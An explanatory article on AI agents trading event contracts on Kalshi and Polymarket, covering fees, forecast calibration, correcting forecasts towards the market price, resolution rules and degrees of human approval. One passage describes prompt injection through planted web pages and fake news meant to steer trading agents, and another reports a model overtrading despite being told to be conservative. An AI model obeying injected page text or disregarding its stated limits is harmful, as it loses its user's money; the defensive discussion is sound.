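# AI agents that trade on prediction markets: what can go wrong, and when a human should approve the trade

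## How prediction markets work and how an AI agent trades on them

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as an election result, an interest rate decision or tomorrow's temperature in New York. The standard contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens under the market's rules and nothing otherwise. For decades these markets were small academic projects such as the Iowa Electronic Markets, which capped trades at modest sums. White's *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there* dates the change to 2020, when Polymarket began taking cryptocurrency for event contracts, and 2021, when Kalshi became the first fully regulated prediction market in the United States. These two exchanges now lead the field, and both let software trade through a programming interface. The newest such software is the AI agent, a language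 model with access to tools, which can read the news, estimate how likely an event is and place the order itself.

### From purchase to payout

Every event contract has two sides, YES and NO. If YES is offered at $0.60, a buyer pays 60 cents and receives $1 if the event happens, for a profit of 40 cents. If the event does not happen, the buyer loses the 60 cents. The buyer can also sell the contract early at whatever price the market then offers.

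The $1 payout comes from the two traders. According to Polymarket's documentation, a new market has no price until one person bids, say, $0.60 for YES and another bids $0.40 for NO. Because the two bids add up to $1, the system matches them and converts the dollar into one YES token and one NO token. The money for the payout is therefore there from the start, and before fees one trader's gain equals the other's loss.

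The same arithmetic is why the price can be read as a probability. If an event has probability p, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth p dollars on average. At a price of $0.60, anyone who puts the probability above 60% expects to gain by buying, and anyone who puts it lower expects to gain by selling, so the price moves until the money on the two sides balances. The price is an imperfect measure of what traders believe, because traders with large accounts move it more than traders with small ones, and because fees and the wait for the payout keep some people from correcting a price they think is wrong. Polymarket's documentation therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that the price "directly represents the market's belief". *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) says more cautiously that prices can often be interpreted as collective forecasts. It cites research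 in which the Iowa markets predicted elections better than polls did long before the vote, along with work on how market design and manipulation affect accuracy.

The price is both what an agent pays for a contract and a competing forecast of the event. When an agent buys YES at $0.60, the seller is willing to bet that the agent's forecast is too high.

### The order book, the spread and fees

A trader buys a contract at one price and sells it at a lower one. The order book lists the standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), with the quantity at each price. In the example, the lowest ask for YES is $0.60 and the highest bid is $0.57, and the three-cent gap between them is the spread. Polymarket's website would display this contract at the midpoint, $0.585, but a buyer pays $0.60 and a seller gets $0.57. When the spread is wider than ten cents, the site instead shows the last traded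 price, which may be old.

Kalshi's data feed returns only bids, so a program has to subtract the best NO bid from $1 to find what a YES contract costs. For example, a bid of $0.40 for NO is equivalent to an offer to sell YES at $0.60. The feed sorts bids from lowest to highest, so a program that took the first entry would be using the worst bid instead of the best.

A taker accepts a standing offer and trades at once, while a maker posts an offer and waits, and may get a better price or no trade at all. Exchanges usually charge takers more. River Markets, a trading firm, gives Kalshi's taker fee as 7% of price × (1 − price) per contract, the same formula Kalshi filed with its regulator in 2022. For 100 contracts at $0.60, the fee is 0.07 × 100 × 0.60 × 0.40, or $1.68. A maker pays about a quarter of this.

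Polymarket uses a similar formula, but its rate depends on the market's subject. The same 100 contracts cost a taker $1.20 in an election or sports market, $0.24 in economics or weather, and nothing in geopolitics. Makers pay no fee. The rates have changed several times in a year. Polymarket introduced its first taker fees in January 2026, and River Markets described a March schedule with rates of 3% to 7%. The top rate is now 5%. An agent that relies on a fee it learned in training, or on one its developer entered last spring, will miscalculate what it owes.

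After the event, somebody has to declare the outcome. The contract's written terms, called the resolution rules, determine which side gets paid and specify the deadline and the source used to decide. On Polymarket, an outside oracle called UMA declares the outcome, and traders can dispute its declaration. Once the outcome is final, each contract is worth either $1 or nothing.

### Kalshi and Polymarket compared

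Kalshi is a US derivatives exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Polymarket's main site runs on a blockchain and is closed to people in the United States. The CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million in 2022 for offering unregistered contracts to US customers. Polymarket later bought a regulated exchange and returned to the country as Polymarket US, which has its own rules and trading fees. As of April 2026, Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule* set the taker fee at 0.10% of the money paid, or about six cents on the $60 purchase above.

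| | Kalshi | Polymarket (main site) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | US dollars | USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar |
| Where the funds sit | An account at the exchange | The user's own crypto wallet |
| Taker fee, 100 contracts at $0.60 | $1.68 | $0 to $1.20 |
| Maker fee, same trade | $0.42 | None |
| Public trade records | No user identifier | Wallet address of each trader |

The second row matters most for safety. Polymarket users keep custody of their funds, and setting up trading requires the wallet's private key, according to Polymarket's developer documentation. An agent that holds this key can make bad trades, and it can also transfer the whole balance to another wallet.

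The difference in the last row affects what outsiders can learn. Anyone can follow a Polymarket wallet and add up its profits, but Kalshi's trade reports do not identify users. Partly for this reason, *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) focuses on Polymarket, with data covering 2.39 million active wallets. Public evidence on how automated traders fare therefore comes mostly from Polymarket and may not apply to Kalshi.

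### The agent's loop

An agent that trades goes through the same steps again and again. Suppose it manages an account of $10,000.

1. It scans the open markets for contracts it may know something about.
2. It gathers evidence: news, data, past cases and the contract's resolution rules.
3. It states a probability. Here it arrives at 0.70 for YES.
4. It compares the probability with the price it would actually pay, $0.60.
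5. It chooses a stake, meaning how much of the $10,000 to put on this one contract.
6. It sends the order, either taking the $0.60 offer or posting a lower bid and waiting.
7. It monitors the position and decides whether news is a reason to sell or buy more.
8. The market settles, and the account gains or loses.

Steps 2 and 3 produce what traders call a thesis, a reasoned view of the event that ends in a probability and a side to buy. Step 4 finds the edge, which is the agent's probability minus the price, here 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. If 0.70 is the right probability, each contract has a 70% chance of gaining 40 cents and a 30% chance of losing 60 cents, so the expected profit is 0.70 × $0.40 − 0.30 × $0.60 = $0.10. On 100 contracts, the expected profit is $10, or $8.32 after Kalshi's taker fee. If the right probability is 0.60, the expected profit is zero before the fee and negative after it.

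Reversing a trade always has a cost. If the agent buys 100 contracts at $0.60 and immediately has to sell them at $0.57, it loses $3 to the spread, even though nothing about the event has changed. On Kalshi it also pays fees of $1.68 to buy and $1.72 to sell, for a total loss of $6.40 on a $60 purchase. An agent that revises its view every few minutes pays the spread and any fees each time it trades on the revision.

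The spread and fees also create a range of forecasts in which the agent should not trade. Buying YES on Kalshi is profitable on average only if the probability of YES is above about 0.617. Buying NO costs $0.43 plus a fee, and is profitable on average only if the probability of YES is below about 0.553. An agent that forecasts 0.59 therefore has no profitable trade, even if it is better informed than the market.

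Arora and Malpani built a test environment that shows a simple version of the loop. It replays recorded order books from four Kalshi events of January 2026. Every five minutes the agent receives a short text with its cash, its positions, the best prices and the time left until settlement, and it responds with requests to look up data or place orders. Its instructions were to trade only on a clear edge, put no more than 20% of the account in one position and be conservative. The model, gpt-4.1-nano, still traded 2,077 contracts and lost $110.62 across four accounts of $1,000. A program that traded at random lost $5.13, mainly because it traded only 83 contracts. The model is small and old, so its loss doesn't show what current systems can do. The experiment does show that writing "be conservative" in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. A hard limit, meaning a restriction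 that code outside the model enforces, would have capped the number of contracts whatever the model decided.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The outcome of one trade can't show whether a forecast of 0.70 was right, because an event with a 0.70 probability still fails to happen three times in ten. Two measures address this by evaluating many forecasts together.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an agent assigns a 70% probability to each of a hundred events and about seventy occur, it is well calibrated at that level. If only sixty occur, it is overconfident, and for a buyer at $0.60 that error eliminates the edge. Good calibration does not guarantee a profit, because an agent that copied the market price every time would be as well calibrated as the market but would have no edge.

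The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 when the event happens and 0.70² = 0.49 when it does not. Someone who always forecasts 0.50 scores 0.25.

If the agent's estimate of 0.70 is the true probability, its expected Brier score is 0.70 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who copied the market's 0.60 would expect 0.22. An edge of ten cents on a 60-cent contract, which is very large for a trader, therefore improves the expected score by only 0.01, the square of the edge. Scores also depend heavily on the questions. An agent that says 95% about events that really are 95% likely will average under 0.05, but if the market price is also $0.95, it will make no profit on average. Customers can therefore learn almost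 nothing about profit from a vendor's low Brier score unless the vendor also gives the market's score on the same questions at the same moment.

### Four degrees of automation

The loop can run with a human in different places, and the differences come down to who accepts the order.

- Advice only. The agent reports that it puts YES at 0.70 against an ask of $0.60, and stops there. A human decides whether to trade and places the order.
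- Per-trade approval. The agent prepares the complete order, for example 100 YES contracts at no more than $0.60. The software sends it only after a human accepts it.
- Standing approval. A human accepts a set of rules once, such as a minimum edge and a maximum stake per market, and the software then trades within them. The investing app Public has offered a version of this on Kalshi's markets since September 2026, as Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reports.
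- No approval. A human puts money in the account, and the agent picks the markets, the stakes and the moment. Polystrat, an agent for Polymarket, works around the clock on its user's behalf in its maker's description.

The last two can be hard to tell apart. A rule such as "trade when the odds look wrong" is technically a standing approval, but it excludes nothing. Numerical rules that code can check do exclude some trades. Even then, the human has approved a policy without seeing any particular forecast, so a trade based on a bad forecast of 0.70 still reaches the exchange if it satisfies the rules.

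### How large the markets are, and how much of the trading is automated

Prediction markets have grown very quickly. Kalshi and Polymarket together handled $0.8 billion of trades in July 2024, $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026, according to Radde's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), which uses data from the information firm The Block. Radde attributes most of the latest jump to sports. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) cites a figure from the investor a16z crypto of $123.6 billion for prediction markets in October, a record. Politics is now a small part of this trading. Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) found that traders put $2.7 billion on the 2026 US midterms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

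Headline volumes can mislead because they usually count contracts at their full $1 value. Buying 100 contracts for $60 counts as $100 of volume, and cheap long shots inflate the total far more. Parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all come true, are often such long shots. They made up about $68 billion of the roughly $142 billion that Kalshi handled in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker (2026) in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* counts only the dollars that takers paid, which totaled $28.41 billion for Polymarket and $24.41 billion for Kalshi from January 2024 to March 2026.

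Some contracts see little trading even when total trading is large. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which uses trading records up to the end of 2025, politics had the highest median activity of any Kalshi subject, at just 127 trades per market. The typical Polymarket contract in comparable subjects had about eight times as many. An agent that scans thousands of markets will find many where almost nobody is trading.

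Software already does much of the trading in some prediction markets. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) examined the addresses that took offers in Polymarket's crypto "up or down" markets between mid-February and mid-March 2026, and labelled an address automated if it traded thousands of times over many days. Automated addresses accounted for 55% to 62% of the volume in markets that last five or fifteen minutes, 45% in hourly markets and 31% in longer ones. In the five-minute markets, 6,189 of these addresses made 56 million trades, about 9,000 each, which is too many for humans to have approved one at a time.

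Most of this software is probably not an AI agent in the sense used here. Armani's method picks out anything that trades often, whether it is a simple script or a language model. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable Polymarket wallets looked like bots, but attributes their success to speed and arbitrage. Such a program can make money without forecasting events, by buying YES and NO together when the pair costs less than $1 or by reacting to a move in the Bitcoin price before Polymarket's traders do. One wallet reportedly turned $300 into more than $400,000 in a month this way. A product that promises to forecast events could easily advertise results like that, but they are poor evidence that it can forecast.

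Agents and simple bots use the same channels. Kalshi's trading interface has seven public usage tiers, some of them tied to trading volume, and Polymarket has 231 registered outside services that route orders to its book. A private user can connect a language model to either exchange, but may be trading against institutions. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes the New York City Council's preliminary findings of November 2026, which describe "highly disproportionate net losses" among individual accounts compared with institutional ones. Chepkova sees more room for judgement in slower markets such as elections, where a few milliseconds don't matter. In those markets, an agent's profit depends on step 3 of the loop, specifically on whether 0.70 was a good estimate.

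## Checking the forecast before it moves money

If the right probability in the running example is 0.55 rather than the agent's 0.70, the 100-contract order loses $6.68 on average after Kalshi's fee. The order looks the same whether the forecast is good or bad, so a check has to cover the forecast and how the agent's earlier forecasts turned out.

### How a forecast goes wrong

A common error is overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models from late 2025 on 300 Kalshi questions. When a model stated more than 90% confidence, its answer was wrong 15% to 32% of the time, even though the prompt told it to be calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but of the 24 events it gave a 70% to 80% chance, only 13 (54%) happened. At that rate, buying at $0.60 loses money, although 24 questions are too few to be sure.

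Nel's scores for GPT-5.2 may be misleading because the model probably reported its confidence in its own answer, while Nel had asked for the probability of YES. It gave only one forecast below 50%, yet it picked the right side 65% of the time on questions that mostly ended in NO. If a trading agent makes the same mistake and reports 0.70 when its confidence in NO is 70%, the software will read that as a 70% chance of YES and buy the wrong side.

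Stale evidence does more damage than overconfidence. A model's training data ends months before the events it has to forecast, so the model depends on search for anything recent. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system of that name, describes a live test on 64 markets that closed in August 2025. The system had a Brier score of 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without it, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Search helps only if the pages are as recent as they look, but publishers often update old articles, which makes their dates unreliable.

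An agent can also count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose a news report justifies moving a forecast from 0.60 to 0.70. That multiplies the odds by 1.56, from 1.5 to 2.33. An agent that finds the report on three websites and treats each copy as new evidence applies the factor three times and arrives at 0.85. An agent can also double-count a report that is older than the price. The traders who set the price at $0.60 have already read it, so an agent that starts from their price and adds the report again gets 0.70 when 0.60 was right.

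Search doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and close, with and without search. The models could not see the market prices. Search improved every model's overall score. On politics, however, GPT-5.2's Brier score was within 1% of the market's without search, but 48% worse than the market's with it.

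Some trades rest on a single persuasive source. The University of Chicago reports that models analysing the same legislative developments gave estimates from 35% to 75% for the chance of AI regulation becoming US federal law before 2026. The 40-point gap came from how each model weighed the evidence. Haifeng Xu, one of the researchers, says that some models "trust all news sources absolutely". A model can write an equally fluent case for 0.45 and for 0.70, so good prose is little evidence that the number is right. A better test is to remove the main source and forecast again. If the forecast drops from 0.70 to 0.61, the whole trade depends on one article, and somebody should read it.

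An article that an agent relies on may be deliberately false. A trader who holds YES contracts could publish an invented report, wait for agents to buy on it, and sell to them at the higher price. The report only has to fool software, and in a market with few traders, a handful of agents may be enough to move the price. The page can also contain text aimed at the model, such as an instruction to treat the event as confirmed, which security researchers call prompt injection. There is little public evidence on how often trading agents meet such pages. Even so, some precautions take little effort, such as tracing each important claim to where it first appeared, requiring a second source with its own access to the facts, and giving less weight to sites with no history. The component that reads web pages should not be able to place orders. Checking the price also helps. If supposedly decisive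 news has been public for hours and a busy market has not moved, the news is probably old, irrelevant or false.

### Why trading picks out the agent's mistakes

An agent trades only where its forecast differs from the price, so its trades are a skewed sample of its forecasts. Suppose YES contracts in 100 markets all have an ask of $0.60 and a bid of $0.57, and each event has a true probability of 0.60. The agent forecasts 0.60 for fifty of them, 0.70 for twenty-five and 0.50 for the other twenty-five. Its average forecast is correct, but it trades only on the fifty wrong forecasts, buying YES where its forecast is too high and NO, at $0.43, where its forecast is too low. If it buys one contract in each of those fifty markets, its forecasts imply an expected profit of $3.40 after Kalshi's fees, but on average it loses $1.60.

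A well-calibrated agent can still overestimate the contracts it chooses to buy. For example, suppose an agent's 0.70 forecasts come true 70% of the time overall, but some are for contracts priced at $0.80 and others for contracts priced at $0.60. If the price contains any information that the agent lacks, the first group will come true more than 70% of the time and the second group less than 70%. The agent buys YES only in the second group, where its forecasts are too high.

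How much of the gap is real depends on who makes the larger errors. In the simplest model, the agent and the market both estimate the true probability with independent errors, and the best estimate lies between them:

best estimate = price + w × (forecast − price)

Here w is the average share of the gap between the agent's forecast and the market price that comes from the market's error. It equals the market's average squared error divided by the sum of the market's and the agent's average squared errors. If the agent is exactly as accurate as the market, w is 0.5, so the agent should lower a forecast of 0.70 to 0.65 when the market price is 0.60. Even if the agent is more accurate than the market, part of the gap is, on average, the agent's own error.

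*AIA Forecaster* measures w directly. On a set of actively traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. The blend that best fitted the outcomes gave the system a weight of 0.33 (interval 0.12 to 0.47) and the price the rest. It scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's disagreements with the price were therefore still informative, even though the system was less accurate overall, and the best blend moved about a third of the way from the price to the system's forecast. On an easier set of questions the best weight was 0.87, so a weight measured in one kind of market can be badly wrong for another.

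### How well current models forecast against the price

Some tests don't compare a model's forecasts with market prices, so they can't show whether the model had an edge. In one such test, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026), Li, Li and Cong gave six models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, with no search or other context. On events after the models' training, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that ended in YES did worse, at 0.216. Newer versions did no better than older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The models answered from memory, which is not how a trading agent works, and the newest of them is well behind current systems.

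ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute expected AI to match superforecasters around November 2026. But in July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as already statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from forecasting platforms and markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

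A trader has to forecast better than the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, compares 527 ForecastBench entries with market prices as of 11 August 2026. Of these entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages entrants, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while they saw one that was ten days older. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard would have scored at least as well by submitting the older price unchanged. Cassi's system is the most promising entry. Its Brier score was 0.022 better than the price's, with an interval from about 0.006 to 0.040. Others had singled it out before Dominus ran the tests, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

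The newest general-purpose models have also become slightly more accurate than the market. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) extend the approach of Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast live markets. They collected 94,453 forecasts from 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events and scored each against the market price at the time of the forecast.

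| Model | Improvement on the market's Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0076 | 0.0014 to 0.0136 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0039 | 0.0008 to 0.0073 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0033 | 0.0003 to 0.0067 |
| GPT-5.5 (better of two prompts) | −0.0056 | −0.0101 to −0.0012 |

These differences are larger than they look. A Brier gain is the square of the edge, so 0.0039 amounts to a correct edge of about six cents on every contract. The results still call for caution, because Gu and colleagues show selected top performers out of 18 models, some with several prompts, and the best of many tends to look better than it is. Kagan also works for Kalshi's research arm. Even so, GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market price and GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate, and stronger models have come out since. Whether such a lead becomes profit depends on the stakes and on trading costs.

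Tournaments against people support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer contest on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The difference was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

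The best results mostly come from specialised systems that organise the search and combine several models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. He also reports that AI and human forecasters who are skilled on other subjects have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI did solve one. A good average score can hide a consistent error like this, and an agent that trades contracts on AI would repeatedly lose money because of it.

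### The price has errors of its own

The market price is hard to beat because it combines the work of many people who have money at stake. On the 2024 US presidential race, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives Polymarket's price an average Brier score of 0.166 and Kalshi's 0.185, where lower is better. Three well-known poll-based models scored 0.241 to 0.252. This was one race with one outcome, so any forecaster who leaned towards Trump would have scored well. Across 56 state and district contracts, Kalshi's lead was much smaller, with a score of 0.041 against 0.046 for The Economist's model. In a six-day comparison, Kalshi's price did better than FiveThirtyEight's forecast in only four of 24 districts.

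Prices also have systematic errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* compares prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, using this equation:

logit(actual frequency) = a + b × logit(price)

The logit of x is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). If a is near zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices match outcomes. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive, while a slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme. The table applies some of the Kalshi slopes to two prices, with a set to zero.

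| Kalshi market and time left | Slope b | $0.60 corresponds to | $0.70 corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, two days to a week | 1.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Sports, one to two days | 1.08 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Weather, under an hour | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

If the running example is a political contract with a week to go, the agent's forecast of 0.70 is close to what past trades at $0.60 would suggest. For a weather contract in its last hour, $0.60 is probably too much to pay for YES.

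The slope also varies with time within a subject. For sports, it is close to 1 in the last two days before resolution but 1.74 more than a month ahead. Trade size matters mainly in Kalshi's political markets, where the slope is 1.19 for trades of one contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. This is surprising because large traders are supposed to be well informed. The pattern is not robust on Polymarket.

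An agent should be careful about trading on these slopes directly. They come from data up to the end of 2025, before the market's recent growth, and by the paper's estimate about half of the raw variation between them is statistical noise. They still show that one correction for all markets is too crude. The price is a strong starting point, and how far the agent's forecast moves from it should depend on the subject and the time left before the market resolves.

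### Correcting the forecast towards the price

The correction needs a record, which software can keep automatically.

1. Before any order goes out, log the probability of YES, the time, the bid and ask, the sources and the version of the model. Log the forecasts that lead to no trade as well.
2. When a market settles, score the forecast and the logged price on the same outcome.
3. Sort the results by subject and by the size of the disagreement with the price.
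4. Estimate w, the share of past gaps that turned out to be real, and apply it to new forecasts in code.

The log has to come first because tests on past events can leak the answers. A search for analysis of a company's share price, for example, may return an article that reveals what the price later did. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of its search results contained such leaks, even with date limits. The effect on its score was under 1%, but a vendor that filters its searches less carefully could have a much larger problem. A forecast timestamped before the event avoids this problem because the outcome is not yet known.

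Sorting scores by subject matters because an average can hide large differences between subjects. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, while Opus 4.6 scored worse on the same 34 geopolitical questions, at 0.229. An upgrade can therefore make an agent worse in the markets it trades, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

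The estimate of w is the sum of (forecast − price) × (outcome − price) over past contracts, divided by the sum of (forecast − price)². Suppose the log holds 400 contracts with a price of $0.60 and a forecast of 0.70, and 264 of the events (66%) happened. The forecasts were ten points above the price and the outcomes averaged six points above it, so w is 0.6. A new forecast of 0.70 at a price of $0.60 becomes 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.66.

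| Share of the gap that is real | Corrected forecast | Expected profit on 100 contracts after Kalshi's fee |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | $8.32 |
| 60% | 0.66 | $4.32 |
| 33% | 0.633 | $1.62 |
| 0% | 0.60 | −$1.68 |

The trade is still worth making at a 60% weight, for about half the profit the agent first expected. At 33%, the weight *AIA Forecaster* found in actively traded markets, almost no profit is left. The formula must use the same kind of price throughout. If that price were the midpoint of $0.585, a 60% weight would give 0.654.

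Showing the model the market price and asking it to take the price into account helps, but the model can still do worse than the price alone. Dominus reports results for ForecastBench's baseline models on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50 and higher is better. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. Using a fixed formula outside the model keeps the model from making the price less accurate in this way. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) likewise found that mixing the market's probability with the model's improved accuracy in markets on which words executives would use in earnings calls.

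### How many settled forecasts the correction needs

A few dozen trades are far too few to show that an agent forecasts better than the market. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates that a forecaster whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 settled forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing it. A forecaster with an advantage of 0.01, which is what a correct ten-cent edge gives, needs about 1,400.

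The same problem affects w. In the worked example, 66% of events happened when the price was $0.60. After 100 such forecasts, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 75%, so w could be below zero or above 100%. The plausible range for w is about 14% to 106% after 400 forecasts, and roughly 37% to 83% after 1,600. The 400 forecasts in the example are therefore enough to suggest that the agent's forecasts add information to the price, but not enough to distinguish a w of 60% from one of 30%.

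These figures assume that the events are independent. Fifty contracts that depend on the same election night provide little more evidence than one contract. Splitting the log by subject also leaves fewer forecasts in each group, so a new agent should pool its subjects at first and separate them as the record grows. Until the agent has several hundred settled forecasts, a share of one third is a reasonable default for busy markets, given the evidence from *AIA Forecaster*. Forecasts cost little and put no money at risk, so the agent can build most of this record before it trades.

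### When the disagreement is large

The formula treats all gaps alike, but large gaps are worth checking separately. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market by more than 20 points in 303 of its 750 forecasts. Where the price was between 40 and 60 cents, Claude's side won 81% of the time. Where the price was within ten cents of $0 or $1, Claude's side won only 20% of the time, and its Brier score was 72% higher than the market's. A 20% win rate can still be profitable on very cheap contracts, so these figures don't measure profit, but they do show that Claude's probabilities were least reliable when the price was near $0 or $1. Some of the forecasts cover the same event at different dates, so the counts overstate the amount of evidence.

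Timing made a similar difference. Claude's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's just after a market opened and 83% higher just before the close, probably because late prices reflect news that the model did not find. Gu and colleagues also found that some models win less often as their disagreement with the price grows. Stronger models' win rates hold steady, but their forecasts rarely differ much from the price. About 94% of Gemini 3's forecasts were within 15 points of it.

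When a model disagrees sharply with the market, betting on its forecast sometimes pays off, and those wins make good advertising. The University of Chicago describes a case in which the model o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market price implied 11%, and the bet returned nine times the stake. But a win is only 2.7 times as likely if the true chance is 30% than if it is 11%, so a single win is weak evidence that the model's estimate was right.

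A practical rule is to hold any trade where the gap between forecast and price exceeds a set size, perhaps 15 points, or where the price is within ten cents of $0 or $1. The agent or a human then checks whether the quoted price is recent and searches for news from the last few hours that would explain it. A second model's agreement is weaker support than it seems, because models tend to make similar errors. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between different models' errors on events after their training. The reviewer should also confirm that the agent has forecast the exact event the contract pays on. A correct forecast of a slightly different event can produce the same large gap, and calibration will not reveal the mistake.

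## Reading the resolution rules

A contract pays according to its written rules, and its title is only a short label for them, so an agent that relies on the title can predict the event it describes correctly and still lose its stake. In Polymarket's Bitcoin "up or down" markets, a price that ends exactly where it started counts as Up. Kalshi had a contract on whether "Star" would appear on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*. The rules concerned words in the lyrics, and YES won. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave this contract to three language models after the fact, and one of them took "Star" to be a performer and answered NO.

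### What the agent has to extract

An agent needs six things from the rules before it makes a forecast. The table lists them for Polymarket's contracts on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran. Those contracts led to one of the largest disputes of 2026. The rule text comes from Orrery's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 30, 2026?*, a page on a market-tracking site.

| What to extract | In the Iran contracts | A likely mistake |
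|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Any agreement that explicitly ends hostilities for good; explicitly temporary agreements don't count | Forecasting a full peace treaty, which is a narrower event |
| Deadline and time zone | 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the stated date | Using 11:59 p.m. UTC, which is four hours too early |
| Named source | Official information from both governments, or a consensus of credible reporting | Relying on a mediator's announcement |
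| What counts as confirmation | Both countries sign or formally adopt a written agreement, or both clearly confirm in public that one is in place | Waiting for a signature, which is only one of the two routes |
| Later clarifications | Polymarket may publish "Additional context" after trading begins | Reading the rules once and never again |
| Who decides | Holders of the UMA token, if traders keep disputing the outcome | Assuming that a judge will apply the text literally |

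The agent should take these items from the rules themselves, because summaries and data fields can be wrong. Orrery's page listed an end date of 31 May for a contract whose title gave 30 June. A program relying on that field would have forecast the wrong month. The page also listed the contract's resolution risk as "LOW" about seven weeks before the dispute began.

An agent should check for new clarifications before every order. Polymarket states in its documentation that clarifications cannot change the fundamental intent of the question, but they can settle a point on which the whole trade depends. Polymarket publishes them on the blockchain, where software can read them.

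Many rules also don't specify whether an event must only happen by the deadline or must also be confirmable by then. The two readings usually give the same answer, so the ambiguity is easy to overlook. But if the deadline is 31 May, they give different answers for an event that happens that day and can't be confirmed until it is announced on 1 June.

### How Polymarket and Kalshi decide the outcome

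Most Polymarket contracts use UMA's "optimistic" oracle, which accepts a proposed outcome unless somebody objects. Polymarket's documentation describes these steps:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond.
2. Other people have two hours to object, and an objector posts a bond of the same size. If nobody objects, the outcome becomes final.
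3. After a first objection, a second round begins with a new proposal. If nobody objects to that one, it stands.
4. After a second objection, people submit evidence and argue on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Holders of the UMA token then vote for about 48 hours. More tokens mean more votes.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Trading continues during that time, so an agent can still sell, but the price will already reflect how other traders expect the vote to go.

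A small trader has little protection against a wrong proposal. An agent that checks its positions once a day can miss the two-hour window. Even if it notices the error in time, objecting requires a $750 bond, more than twelve times the $60 purchase in the running example. The agent therefore depends on larger traders to object. For those traders, $750 is very little money, so neither a proposal nor an objection is strong evidence of how the market will resolve.

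The voting system also rewards agreement. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winning side. This is meant to make honest voting profitable, and it works when the facts are clear, because every voter expects the others to choose the true answer. When the rules are ambiguous, voters profit by guessing what the others will choose, and an agent that holds a disputed contract has to make the same guess.

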